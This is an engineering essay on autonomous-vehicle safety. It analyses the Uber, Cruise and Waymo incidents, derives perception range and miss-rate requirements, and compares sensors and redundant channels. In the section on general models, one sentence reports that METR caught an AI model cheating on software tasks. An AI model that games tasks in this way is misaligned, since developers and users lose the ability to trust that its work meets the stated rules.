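The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within those limits, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

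At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so it could not have reached full braking in the time left even without the suppression. By a rough calculation, braking at once within both limits, with about 22 metres to go, would have lowered the impact speed to about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 38 km/h.

Perception failed because the software never classified the woman correctly. The definition seems to have been the larger failure, because the car detected an object but its rules discarded the evidence that it was moving. A rule that kept the object's earlier positions could have predicted her path however the software classified her. Execution also failed, if we count the operator as part of the system. The NTSB listed the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment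 as a contributing factor.

Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks and relied on its operators to deal with it. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

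After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians, keep the history of reclassified objects and remove the suppression. It then ran the crash's sensor data through the newer software, which classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own simulation. The software also included other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

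### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

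The car moved the second time because its software was following a rule. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software chose what to do after a collision based on factors including who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Here the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and chose to pull over.

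The recall report presents this as a fault in collision detection, and perception did fail. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the car lost track of the woman when the Nissan hit her, and that a side camera had part of her legs in view throughout. But he also criticises the decision to let a car move after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian. The car requested remote guidance but started moving about 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, without waiting for an answer.

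His criticism seems right, because the rule made a person's safety depend on a fine distinction that the software had to draw immediately after a crash. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane while waiting. Moving is better only if

p × H < B

If H is 100,000 times B (an illustrative ratio), the car should stay still unless it is at least 99.999% sure that nobody is underneath. It can't be that sure if its classifier can't reliably tell a frontal impact from a side impact. Blocking a lane also causes problems, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis obstructing roads and emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that such complaints may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, though the published investigation doesn't confirm this.

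The specification also had an earlier gap. The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman replies that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. He adds that the Cruise car accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was in the crosswalk in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a person in a crosswalk. A car that followed that rule would have had more time to react, whether or not anyone had foreseen the collision with the Nissan.

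In a hazard analysis of the pull-over function, the analysts only have to ask what happens if someone is under the car, and a person can end up there in many ways. They don't need to consider the full sequence of events, which was unusual and which Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical" in their first analysis.

Mining would probably have missed this accident. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) describes it as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than 5 million miles (8 million km). If a fleet drives a distance D without such an injury, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate is about 3/D. For 8 million km, that limit is one injury every 2.7 million km. If the 950 cars in the recall had each driven 100 km a day (an illustrative figure), they would have covered 2.7 million km in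 four weeks.

Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car still. One subsystem both detected the collision and chose the response, so the recall report leaves it unclear whether Cruise corrected the classification, the rule or both.

### Waymo in San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections and added to the congestion. The specification covered dark signals. Waymo said in a blog post that its cars treat them as four-way stops, as California law requires, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm a decision before proceeding, and so many asked at once that a backlog built up and some waited in the road.

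Suppose 20 staff each answer two requests a minute, and 60 requests arrive every minute. These figures are illustrative, as Waymo didn't publish its own. The backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes, even though each car is behaving as its designers intended.

The failure was mostly in how correct behaviour was defined for the fleet. Perception doesn't appear to have been the main problem, since the cars recognised the signals as dark. Asking for confirmation was a sensible requirement for one car, but it relied on requests arriving more or less independently. The power failure was a common-cause event, affecting many cars at the same time, and the remote service lacked the capacity to execute its part.

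Past data could have been falsely reassuring here. Waymo said the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, so recordings of those outages would have shown cars that coped. Analysts could have found the problem through a hazard analysis, by asking what happens if every car needs help at once. Waymo planned to give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

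The Cruise car should have waited for a person, but the Waymo cars caused trouble by waiting for one. A fallback rule of "ask a human when unsure" therefore also needs a time limit and a default action for when nobody answers. The right default depends on whether moving or standing still could do more harm.

### Whether general models can fill the gaps

Some developers hope they won't need to list so many situations. A large model's training data includes text and images about power cuts, jaywalkers and people trapped under vehicles, so the model might respond sensibly to an event that no engineer anticipated, much as a new human driver does.

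The 2026 results of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* and *VL-DPO* on Waymo's rated scenes give this idea some support, because they suggest that general models have learned a good deal about acceptable driving. But neither result tests whether a model would identify a hazard that its developers' specification leaves out.

Other evidence suggests caution. *SanDRA* (2025) does not rely on its language model to interpret traffic rules, and in 2026 METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks. Those tasks are a weak basis for predicting how a car would behave, but the cheating shows that greater ability doesn't guarantee compliance with a stated rule. Sifakis and Harel also object that systems based entirely on machine learning are hard to explain, which makes it difficult to justify using them where lives are at stake.

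The three failures make often-repeated claims about common sense less convincing, because ignorance was only part of the problem. Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. A general model that received only the labels "unknown object, stationary" would have had little reason to brake. If it had used the forward camera instead, it would have had about 2 seconds to react, the time between the woman appearing in the recording and the crash.

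General models look more promising when a decision can wait several seconds. A stationary car that has just hit someone can spend ten seconds examining its side camera images, and a model that recognised the woman's legs could have stopped the Cruise car from moving again. Developers can also use such models before release to suggest hazards that the analysts have overlooked. Engineers can reject a bad suggestion in a few minutes and turn a good one into a written requirement that other people can inspect and test.

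## From required behaviour to what the system must perceive

A car cannot follow a rule to stop for any pedestrian in its path if its perception system detects the pedestrian too late. Every such rule therefore implies a perception requirement, which states what the system must detect, how far away, how soon and how reliably. The distance follows from simple mechanics, and the reliability follows from the number of crashes people will tolerate. Writing the requirement so that a neural network can be tested against it is harder, and researchers have proposed several quite different ways to do so.

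### The required detection range

After a pedestrian comes into view, the car keeps its speed while the software processes the sensor readings, plans a response and applies the brakes. It then slows to a stop. With speed v, total delay t and braking rate b, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / 2b

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car with a delay of 0.5 seconds travels 6.9 metres before it brakes. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 metres, so perception has to report the pedestrian from at least 23 metres away. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

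| Situation | Speed | Delay | Braking | Required range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow street, emergency braking | 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m |
| City street, emergency braking | 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 23 m |
| City street, slippery surface | 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 39 m |
| City street, gentle braking | 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 55 m |
| Motorway | 110 km/h | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 147 m |

Gentle braking more than doubles the required perception range at 50 km/h, so a developer who wants a comfortable ride needs better perception than one who only wants to avoid crashes. At 110 km/h, every extra 0.1 seconds of processing adds 3 metres to the required range.

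Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) present *CODEI*, a method for choosing a robot's hardware and software together. They ask whether a car that never exceeds 30 km/h needs to detect a pedestrian at 1 km, 50 metres or 10 metres. By the formula, 10 metres is just enough on a dry road, 50 metres leaves a generous margin, and paying for 1 km would waste money.

Turning across oncoming traffic can require a longer sensing range than stopping in lane. If the turn takes 5 seconds, a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so the car needs three times the range it needs for stopping. To account for different manoeuvres, Milojevic and colleagues simulate the car's task and record which places the planner has to check for obstacles. Those checks become the perception requirements, which depend on what the designers assume about other road users. If the designers know little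 about how objects move, they have to allow for movement in any direction at any speed, which makes the sensors more expensive.

### When a van blocks the view

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between the parked vans 10 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 45 km/h. A sensor with a range of 200 metres would make no difference, because the van blocks its view until the pedestrian emerges. Here the engineer has to take the distance d as given and solve the formula for speed:

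v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With the same delay and braking rate, a clear view of 20 metres allows 46 km/h, 10 metres allows 30 km/h and 5 metres allows 19 km/h. Even perfect perception with no delay would raise the 10-metre limit only to 39 km/h. The requirement must therefore limit the car's speed rather than rely on a better sensor. It can also specify side clearance. With an extra metre between the car and the vans, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s takes another two-thirds of a second to reach the car's path, and a car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in that time.

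Planning for 10 metres is a decision about acceptable risk, because somebody can step out only 5 metres ahead. A car travelling at 30 km/h would then hit them at about 28 km/h.

The one remaining requirement for perception in this scene is to report that part of the street is hidden. A system that reports only the objects it has detected gives the same empty list for a clear pavement as for a hidden one, so the planner gets no information that would make it slow down.

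### How many pedestrians perception may miss

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a pedestrian conflict (a situation in which it will hit someone unless it reacts) once every 1,000 km, and that a regulator tolerates one crash from a missed detection every 100 million km. The car meets 100,000 conflicts in that distance, so if every miss leads to a crash, perception may miss at most 1 conflict in 100,000. A late detection counts as a miss, because if the car needs 23 metres to avoid a pedestrian, detecting them at 15 metres doesn't prevent the crash.

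Some published targets are stricter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) cites one proposal for 10 million hours between perception failures that could make the car behave unsafely, and the original paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which argues for about one safety-critical failure per billion hours. At an average of 50 km/h, 100 million km takes 2 million hours, so these targets are 5 and 500 times as demanding as the illustrative budget. The comparison is rough because the published targets count all dangerous failures, including those that don't end in a crash.

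Developers usually report how often a detector is right on individual images. This figure can't be converted into a miss rate per conflict, because errors in successive images aren't independent. If they were, a detector that finds the pedestrian in 99% of images, given ten images in the last second before the car must brake, would miss the pedestrian in all ten with a negligible probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

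However, errors in successive images are correlated because the images are nearly the same. A pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge is still hard to see a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in every image and detects the rest in every image. Its accuracy per image is still 99%, but it misses 1 conflict in 100, which is 1,000 times the budget.

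Testers should therefore count encounters and record whether perception reported each pedestrian by the required distance and then kept track of them. Existing tracking measures capture only part of this. Hoss and colleagues describe one that treats an object as "mostly tracked" if the system follows it for more than 80% of the time. A pedestrian whom the system loses for the last second of a six-second approach would still count as mostly tracked.

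### False alarms

A detector could meet almost any miss budget by reporting a pedestrian on the slightest evidence. The car would then brake for people who aren't there, which annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the detector processes 10 images a second and reports an imaginary pedestrian in the car's lane in 1 image in 100,000. At 50 km/h, the car would have a false alarm about every 140 km, or seven for every real conflict.

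The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for confirmation. Requiring three detections in a row delays the response by 0.2 seconds, which adds nearly 3 metres to the required range at 50 km/h. The one-second suppression that Uber used because of false alarms would add 14 metres. Engineers therefore can't set the range, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A complete requirement for the city street might be that at speeds up to 50 km/h on dry roads, perception must report any pedestrian in the car's path by 23 metres, fail to do so in at most 1 conflict in 100,000, and cause at most one needless emergency stop per 10,000 km.

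Hoss and colleagues report that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, manufacturers should support their claims about perception with at least a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. But they point out that a rate alone counts every false alarm equally, though only some are dangerous.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

An imaginary pedestrian on a distant pavement changes nothing, while one directly ahead may cause an emergency stop. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score errors by how much they change the car's plan. They train a neural network to predict where the car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and a list of nearby objects. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's list, and compare the predictions:

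PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

The sum runs over future moments. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. Suppose that, given the true objects, the network assigns a 90% chance that the car carries on and a 10% chance that it stops. If a falsely detected object ahead reverses those figures, the divergence is 1.76. If missing a distant parked car changes them only to 89% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0005.

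The researchers used nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The worst mistake they found in a leading detector of the time was an imaginary object right in front of the car, which made the planner predict that the car would stop. They also surveyed people online about 75 scenes in which their planner-based measure and the standard nuScenes score differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. People agreed with the planner-based measure in 79% of 730 responses. That figure is only a rough guide, because the errors in the survey were artificial and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

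*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores change with the planner and are comparable only within a single planner, which makes the measure awkward to use as a safety requirement. An unchanged detector could score worse after a developer updates the planner. The measure also misses perception errors about anything the planner doesn't take as input. The network that Philion and colleagues trained receives a map and a list of objects but nothing about hidden areas, so a perception system that fails to notice the space behind a van is not penalised.

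RSS can avoid depending on one planner because it defines danger without reference to any particular software. A "safety-critical miss" is a scene that is dangerous under RSS but looks safe in the car's own estimate. A "safety-critical ghost" is the reverse. These definitions give a tester a clear pass or fail, but when Hoss and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2021, they knew of no demonstration on real data and no version that covered errors lasting several moments.

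### Human vision as the pass mark

A planner-based score ranks detectors but doesn't determine which are good enough. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the pass mark on human judgement in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They require that if frost or blur doesn't change a person's judgement about an image, it shouldn't change the network's either.

To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed images to about 2,000 participants for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether the image contained a car. They altered the images in eight ways, including frost, brightness, blur and noise, and measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84 on one set of photographs. The requirement for a network is then

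accuracy on images with a change of up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A related requirement is that the network's answers stay the same after the change. Testing this doesn't require labelled images, because it only involves comparing the answers from before and after.

The researchers tested 13 image-recognition networks. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. Under noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%. That drop is smaller than the margin of error, but the network still failed because passing requires confidence that accuracy does not fall. The researchers weren't surprised, since nobody had trained these networks on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

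This approach turns the idea of seeing as well as a person into something a program can check, and it works on any network without examining its internals. But Hu and colleagues tested single images, so their results don't show whether a network recovers in the next image or misses the same car for a full second. The limits also apply only to similar images. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a set of smaller, blurrier pictures. In fog too thick for people to see through, the requirement sets no standard for the network, though the car still has to avoid hitting anyone. The requirement seems most useful as a check for weaknesses in a detector, alongside separate requirements for range and miss rate.

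### Driving within the uncertainty

Developers can also accept that perception will be uncertain and make the car's behaviour depend on the degree of uncertainty. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) treat perception as a form of measurement and propose that safety requirements should limit its uncertainty. They and their colleagues applied this idea to RSS in *PURSS* (2020).

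In their scheme, perception reports a set of possible situations instead of a single best guess. The car may take an action only if RSS classes the action as safe in all of them. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who is between 29 and 31 metres away with 95% confidence. We can put this into the stopping formula. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² after 0.5 seconds could drive at 58 km/h if the pedestrian were exactly 30 metres away, but only at 57 km/h if it must allow for 29 metres. With an uncertainty of 5 metres either way, the limit falls to 52 km/h. More accurate perception lets the car drive faster with the same level of safety.

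The same rule applies to categories. If the software is sure that something is in the lane but can't tell whether it is a moving vehicle or a fixed obstacle, the car has to act as if it were fixed. An error that leaves the set of safe actions unchanged doesn't matter. In slides on the method, Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, derives requirements of very different strictness:

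| What perception must get right | Accuracy | Tolerated error level | Share of driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something obstructs the lane | Distance to within 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Whether the obstruction is a vehicle ahead or a fixed object | Distance to within 25 cm, speed to within 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

It makes sense to spend most of the effort on judging whether the lane is clear, because a mistake there can kill someone, while a mistake about what is in the lane mostly leads to unnecessary caution. The slides don't specify whether the error levels apply to each image, each hour or each encounter. This choice could greatly change the requirement, because errors persist from one image to the next.

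The guarantee also holds only if the true situation is in the reported set. At 95% confidence, it is missing one time in 20, which is 5,000 times the illustrative miss budget. Even if Uber's software in Tempe had considered every category it tried for the woman, it might still have been wrong, because for most of the approach none of its predictions had her crossing the road.

A detector's stated confidence can be wrong too. Hoss and colleagues describe a detector that assigns 80% to 90% confidence to pedestrian detections that are correct only 70% of the time. Testers can measure and correct this overconfidence. However, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety during operation, notes that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but don't guarantee safety. Czarnecki's slides, which predate the publication of *PURSS*, conclude that developers could not yet assure machine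 learning to the levels that collision avoidance requires.

Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend RSS by first choosing a risk threshold, then calculating safe distances so that the chance of needing a larger distance stays below it. The method suits a regulator who has already decided how much risk to tolerate, provided the uncertainty estimates are right.

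### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true situation, which perception outputs are good enough for the rest of the system to stay safe. Engineers prove that the controller is safe whenever the perception outputs satisfy the contract, then test whether the neural network's outputs satisfy it.

Take a car at 50 km/h that starts its emergency response when perception reports a pedestrian within 30 metres. It needs 23 metres to stop. The contract can therefore say that when the pedestrian is really 23 metres away, the reported distance must be no more than 30 metres. Perception may overestimate the distance by up to 7 metres, and an underestimate only makes the car brake early. If tests in low sun reveal overestimates of 9 metres, the contract fails there. The developers can make the car respond at a reported 35 metres, lower its speed, or exclude low sun from the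 operational design domain. (These figures are illustrative.)

Engineers don't always have to work out the contract by hand. In *Verifying Controllers*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) built simplified models of perception in simulation for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot, and used standard program-analysis tools to check each model together with the rest of the system. They also measured how lighting, road surface and plant type affected the models' precision. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that generate contracts automatically. They tried the algorithms on lane tracking for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows crop rows, and report that the contracts generalised well to new images collected while the systems ran.

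Contracts can also show where a system shouldn't operate. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their method refines the contract using both test data and the safety requirement, and it found that a low sun might make the system unsafe. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require the system to converge on its intended path as well as avoid unsafe states. Their contracts use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that must keep falling. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* applies this to automated landing, using simulated and Google Earth images to find the conditions in which the aircraft stays stable.

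Some newer work tries to correct perception when it breaks the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, then adjusts the real perception output, which can have larger errors in rain and fog, to keep the whole system safe. The method considers which true situations could have produced a given reading and intervenes if any of them might be dangerous.

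Of the approaches so far, contracts seem closest to what an engineer needs, because they connect a measurable error to a rule about the whole vehicle. But a network that kept to its contract on 10,000 test images may break it on a street unlike any of them, and the proof about the controller then no longer applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating a safety guarantee and measuring how well the model behind it applies to the real world. Contracts also become harder to write as scenes become more crowded, since a lane tracker only has to report a few numbers, while a car on a city street has to report every person and vehicle that matters.

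### Networks with no interface to test

Most of these methods compare perception's output with the truth, but an end-to-end network plans directly from sensor readings, so it may have no perception output to check against a contract.

One reply is to train the network to report its detections as well, but correct reports don't prove that it uses those detections to plan. It might list a pedestrian at 23 metres and still plan a path through that pedestrian if the two outputs depend on different parts of the network.

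Another is to test only the behaviour of the whole car, for instance by revealing a dummy pedestrian 23 metres ahead and checking that the car stops. This test matters most to the person in the road, but it makes failures harder to diagnose. If an end-to-end car fails to stop, the engineers may not know whether it detected the dummy too late or detected it in time but planned badly. Hoss and colleagues cite NHTSA guidance that looking at perception's output makes testing much easier, since it shows the distance at which the car detected an obstacle and whether it classified the obstacle correctly.

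The method of Hu and colleagues suggests a partial remedy. It needs no access to the network's internals, and its check for unchanged answers needs no labels. A tester could add frost or noise to recorded images, within the range people tolerate, and check that the planned path stays nearly the same. Hu and colleagues tried the method only on image recognition, so its value for planned paths is untested. It would also miss a network that ignores the pedestrian in both the original and the altered image.

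A developer can instead put the requirement on a separate system. *Synergistic Simplex* pairs the learned network with a safety layer that engineers can verify, so that the vehicle tolerates the network's mistakes as they happen. This resembles the simplex architecture that Hasuo recommends for RSS. A separate safety layer seems the most convincing reply for preventing collisions, because testers can compare its output with the truth. However, the safety layer must still detect a pedestrian by 23 metres, and it must rarely raise false alarms, or the car will keep braking unnecessarily.

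Engineers can work out what information the task requires whatever software the robot uses. Milojevic and colleagues assume separate modules for perception and planning, but argue that their approach adapts to other designs if engineers can identify the information the robot needs. For the motorway, engineers can check whether a sensor supplies evidence of an obstacle 147 metres away before they train anything.

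## Choosing sensors that meet the perception requirements

Once engineers know that a car must report an obstacle 147 metres away on a motorway and a pedestrian 23 metres away in a city, they can rule out many sensors with simple calculations from their datasheets. A sensible order is to compare what each kind of sensor measures with what the car needs, check the resolution, work out how much a second sensor adds, and then search for the cheapest set that covers the whole task. Information theory can also be used to check whether any software could succeed with a given sensor.

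### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Measures directly | Software must infer | Works poorly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Distance, speed, type of object | Darkness, low sun, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car | Shape, type of object, sideways speed | Clutter from metal surfaces, weak echoes from people, mud or wet snow on its cover |
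| Lidar | Distance in each direction | Type of object and, for most models, speed | Fog, dust, spray, very dark surfaces, a dirty window |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation in each direction | Distance, speed, type of object | Surroundings as warm as a person, thick fog, ordinary glass in front of it |

A single camera image can be misleading about distance. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres fills the same height in the picture as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. The point where the feet meet the road usually shows which it is, unless a parked car hides the feet. Two cameras side by side can triangulate, with an error of about

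error = Z²·e / (f·B)

where Z is the distance, e is the error in matching the two images, f is the focal length (both in pixels) and B is the gap between the cameras. With illustrative values of 0.25 pixels for e, 7,165 pixels for f and 0.5 metres for B, the error is 4 centimetres at 23 metres but 1.5 metres at 147 metres.

Lidar and radar send out their own signal and time its echo, so they also work in the dark. A lidar pulse returns from 147 metres in about a millionth of a second, and a timing error of a billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Radar also measures speed, because movement towards the car raises the frequency of the echo. It can't measure sideways movement this way, so a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car may look as stationary as the road.

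Lidar works well at night, but fog weakens its signal considerably. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. If visibility is 100 metres, light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches a camera about 22% as strong as it would in clear air. A lidar pulse crosses the same fog twice, so only about 5% of the usual echo returns, and the droplets add echoes of their own. Fog and dust hardly weaken the waves from a typical car radar, because these are about 4 millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide.

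Dirt can affect any of these sensors, and it stays until something removes it. A splash of mud on a lens may block the same part of the view for the next 10 kilometres.

### Checking the resolution

If the obstacle on the motorway is a piece of debris 0.2 metres wide, it spans 0.2/147 radians, or about 0.08 degrees, at 147 metres. The sensors in the table are illustrative.

| Sensor | Spacing between readings | Readings across the debris |
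|---|---|---|
| Camera, 3,840 pixels over 120 degrees | 0.031° | 2.5 |
| Camera, 3,840 pixels over 30 degrees | 0.008° | 10 |
| Thermal camera, 640 pixels over 30 degrees | 0.047° | 1.7 |
| Lidar | 0.1° | 0 or 1 |
| Lidar | 0.05° | 1 or 2 |

Two or three pixels might be enough to show that something is there, but they are hardly enough to tell a brick from a paper bag. The narrow camera does much better, but the car needs four of them to cover the same 120 degrees, which gives its computer four times as many pixels to process. The coarser lidar's beams are 26 centimetres apart at that distance, so they can miss the debris.

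Resolution is a much smaller problem in the city. A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide at 23 metres spans 1.2 degrees, which is 40 pixels on the wide camera and about 12 columns of returns from the coarser lidar.

Newer lidars have finer resolution. Hesai (2025), a Chinese lidar maker, announced a long-range model, the ETX, with 800 channels, a range of 400 metres on a surface that reflects 10% of the light, and a resolution of 0.05 by 0.025 degrees. Hesai's product page gives 0.05 by 0.05 degrees instead. If the debris is also 0.2 metres tall, it would produce three to eight returns at the finer resolution and one to four at the coarser one, so a buyer would need to find out which figure is right.

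The 400-metre range doesn't show whether the lidar can detect debris either. One Chinese test method defines a lidar's range as the greatest distance at which it detects a 2 by 2.5 metre target more than half the time. At 400 metres, a lidar with beams 0.05 degrees apart in both directions would place about 40 of them on such a target. A detection rate of just over half is also far from the illustrative budget of one missed pedestrian conflict in 100,000.

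The size of a radar's antenna limits its resolution. The smallest angle it can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a 10-centimetre antenna separates objects about 2.2 degrees apart. At 23 metres that is 0.9 metres, and if a person stands closer than that to a parked van, the van's much stronger echo may hide them. Separating objects 0.08 degrees apart would take an antenna almost 3 metres wide, wider than the car. Echoes also weaken with the fourth power of distance. If a lorry reflects 100 times as much as a pedestrian (an illustrative ratio), a radar that can detect the lorry at 300 metres detects the pedestrian only at about 95 metres.

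### How much a second channel adds

Suppose a camera system misses 1 pedestrian conflict in 10,000, which is ten times the allowed rate. The developer adds a second, equally good system, and the car brakes if either reports a pedestrian. If their misses are independent, both will miss the pedestrian in only 1 in 100 million conflicts.

Two systems rarely fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event defeats both at once. If p is the miss rate of each system and β is the share of its misses that have a common cause, the chance that both miss is

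P = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both systems miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |

If a common cause is behind just 1% of misses, both systems miss together about 100 times as often as you would calculate by multiplying their miss rates. That cause then accounts for 99% of the double misses, so reducing the misses specific to one system hardly helps.

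This can happen even if the systems share no faulty part. Suppose, again for illustration, that each system misses 1 conflict in 100,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and that 1% of conflicts happen in fog. Each system then misses about 1 in 9,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about 1 in a million, because nearly all the double misses happen in fog. Developers therefore need to multiply the miss rates separately for each condition and then combine the results. A parked van is a more complete common cause, because it can block a camera, a lidar and a radar at once.

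The second system also adds false alarms. If each system causes one needless emergency stop every 10,000 km, a car that brakes for either will make one about every 5,000 km. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses about 2 conflicts in 10,000. With three systems and a majority vote, one system's missed conflict or false alarm is not enough to make the car respond wrongly, but a common cause can still make two systems fail together.

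### Mobileye's two separate channels

Most developers combine data from their sensors into one model of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors used this way are complementary, not redundant, because the car depends on all of them to build a single model. Mobileye instead built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production car combines the two systems. Each system has to detect everything relevant and build its own model, which passes separately through the company's RSS rules. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

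Mobileye's web page *True Redundancy* also claims that validating a fused system takes hundreds of millions of hours of data, while validating separate channels takes only tens of thousands. The 2020 article made the same comparison with millions of hours.

The larger saving depends on the channels being independent. Suppose the target is one failure per 100 million hours. A developer who tests the whole system needs about 300 million hours without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. If two independent channels each fail in 1 hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Supporting the 1-in-10,000 rate takes only about 30,000 hours for each channel.

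But testing the channels separately can't show that they are independent. Engineers would have to run both together and see what the radar-lidar channel did whenever the camera channel failed. To meet the target, no more than 1 camera failure in 10,000 may share a cause with a radar-lidar failure. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 camera failures with no shared failures among them. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, collecting them takes 300 million hours, so testing the channels separately no longer saves time.

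Developers can shorten this by testing where failures are frequent, such as at night, in heavy spray or with mud on the sensors. They can also argue from physics that darkness and glare disable cameras but leave radar and lidar mostly unaffected. That argument seems to be the best part of Mobileye's case. It is weaker for thick fog, which affects both cameras and lidar, and it doesn't cover a wrong assumption in RSS, which both channels would share. Neither of Mobileye's pages gives measured failure rates for the channels or a measured share of failures that have a common cause.

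Keeping the channels separate can also waste weak evidence. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against an object being in the lane, and each channel has a faint reading that raises the odds of an object by a factor of 20. Either reading alone gives a probability of 17%, which the car might reasonably ignore. Together, if their errors are independent, they give 80%. A fused system could therefore brake for an object that a system with separate channels would ignore. But Shashua points out that if one separate channel fails, the car can continue on the other, while a car with tightly fused sensors has to stop driving at once.

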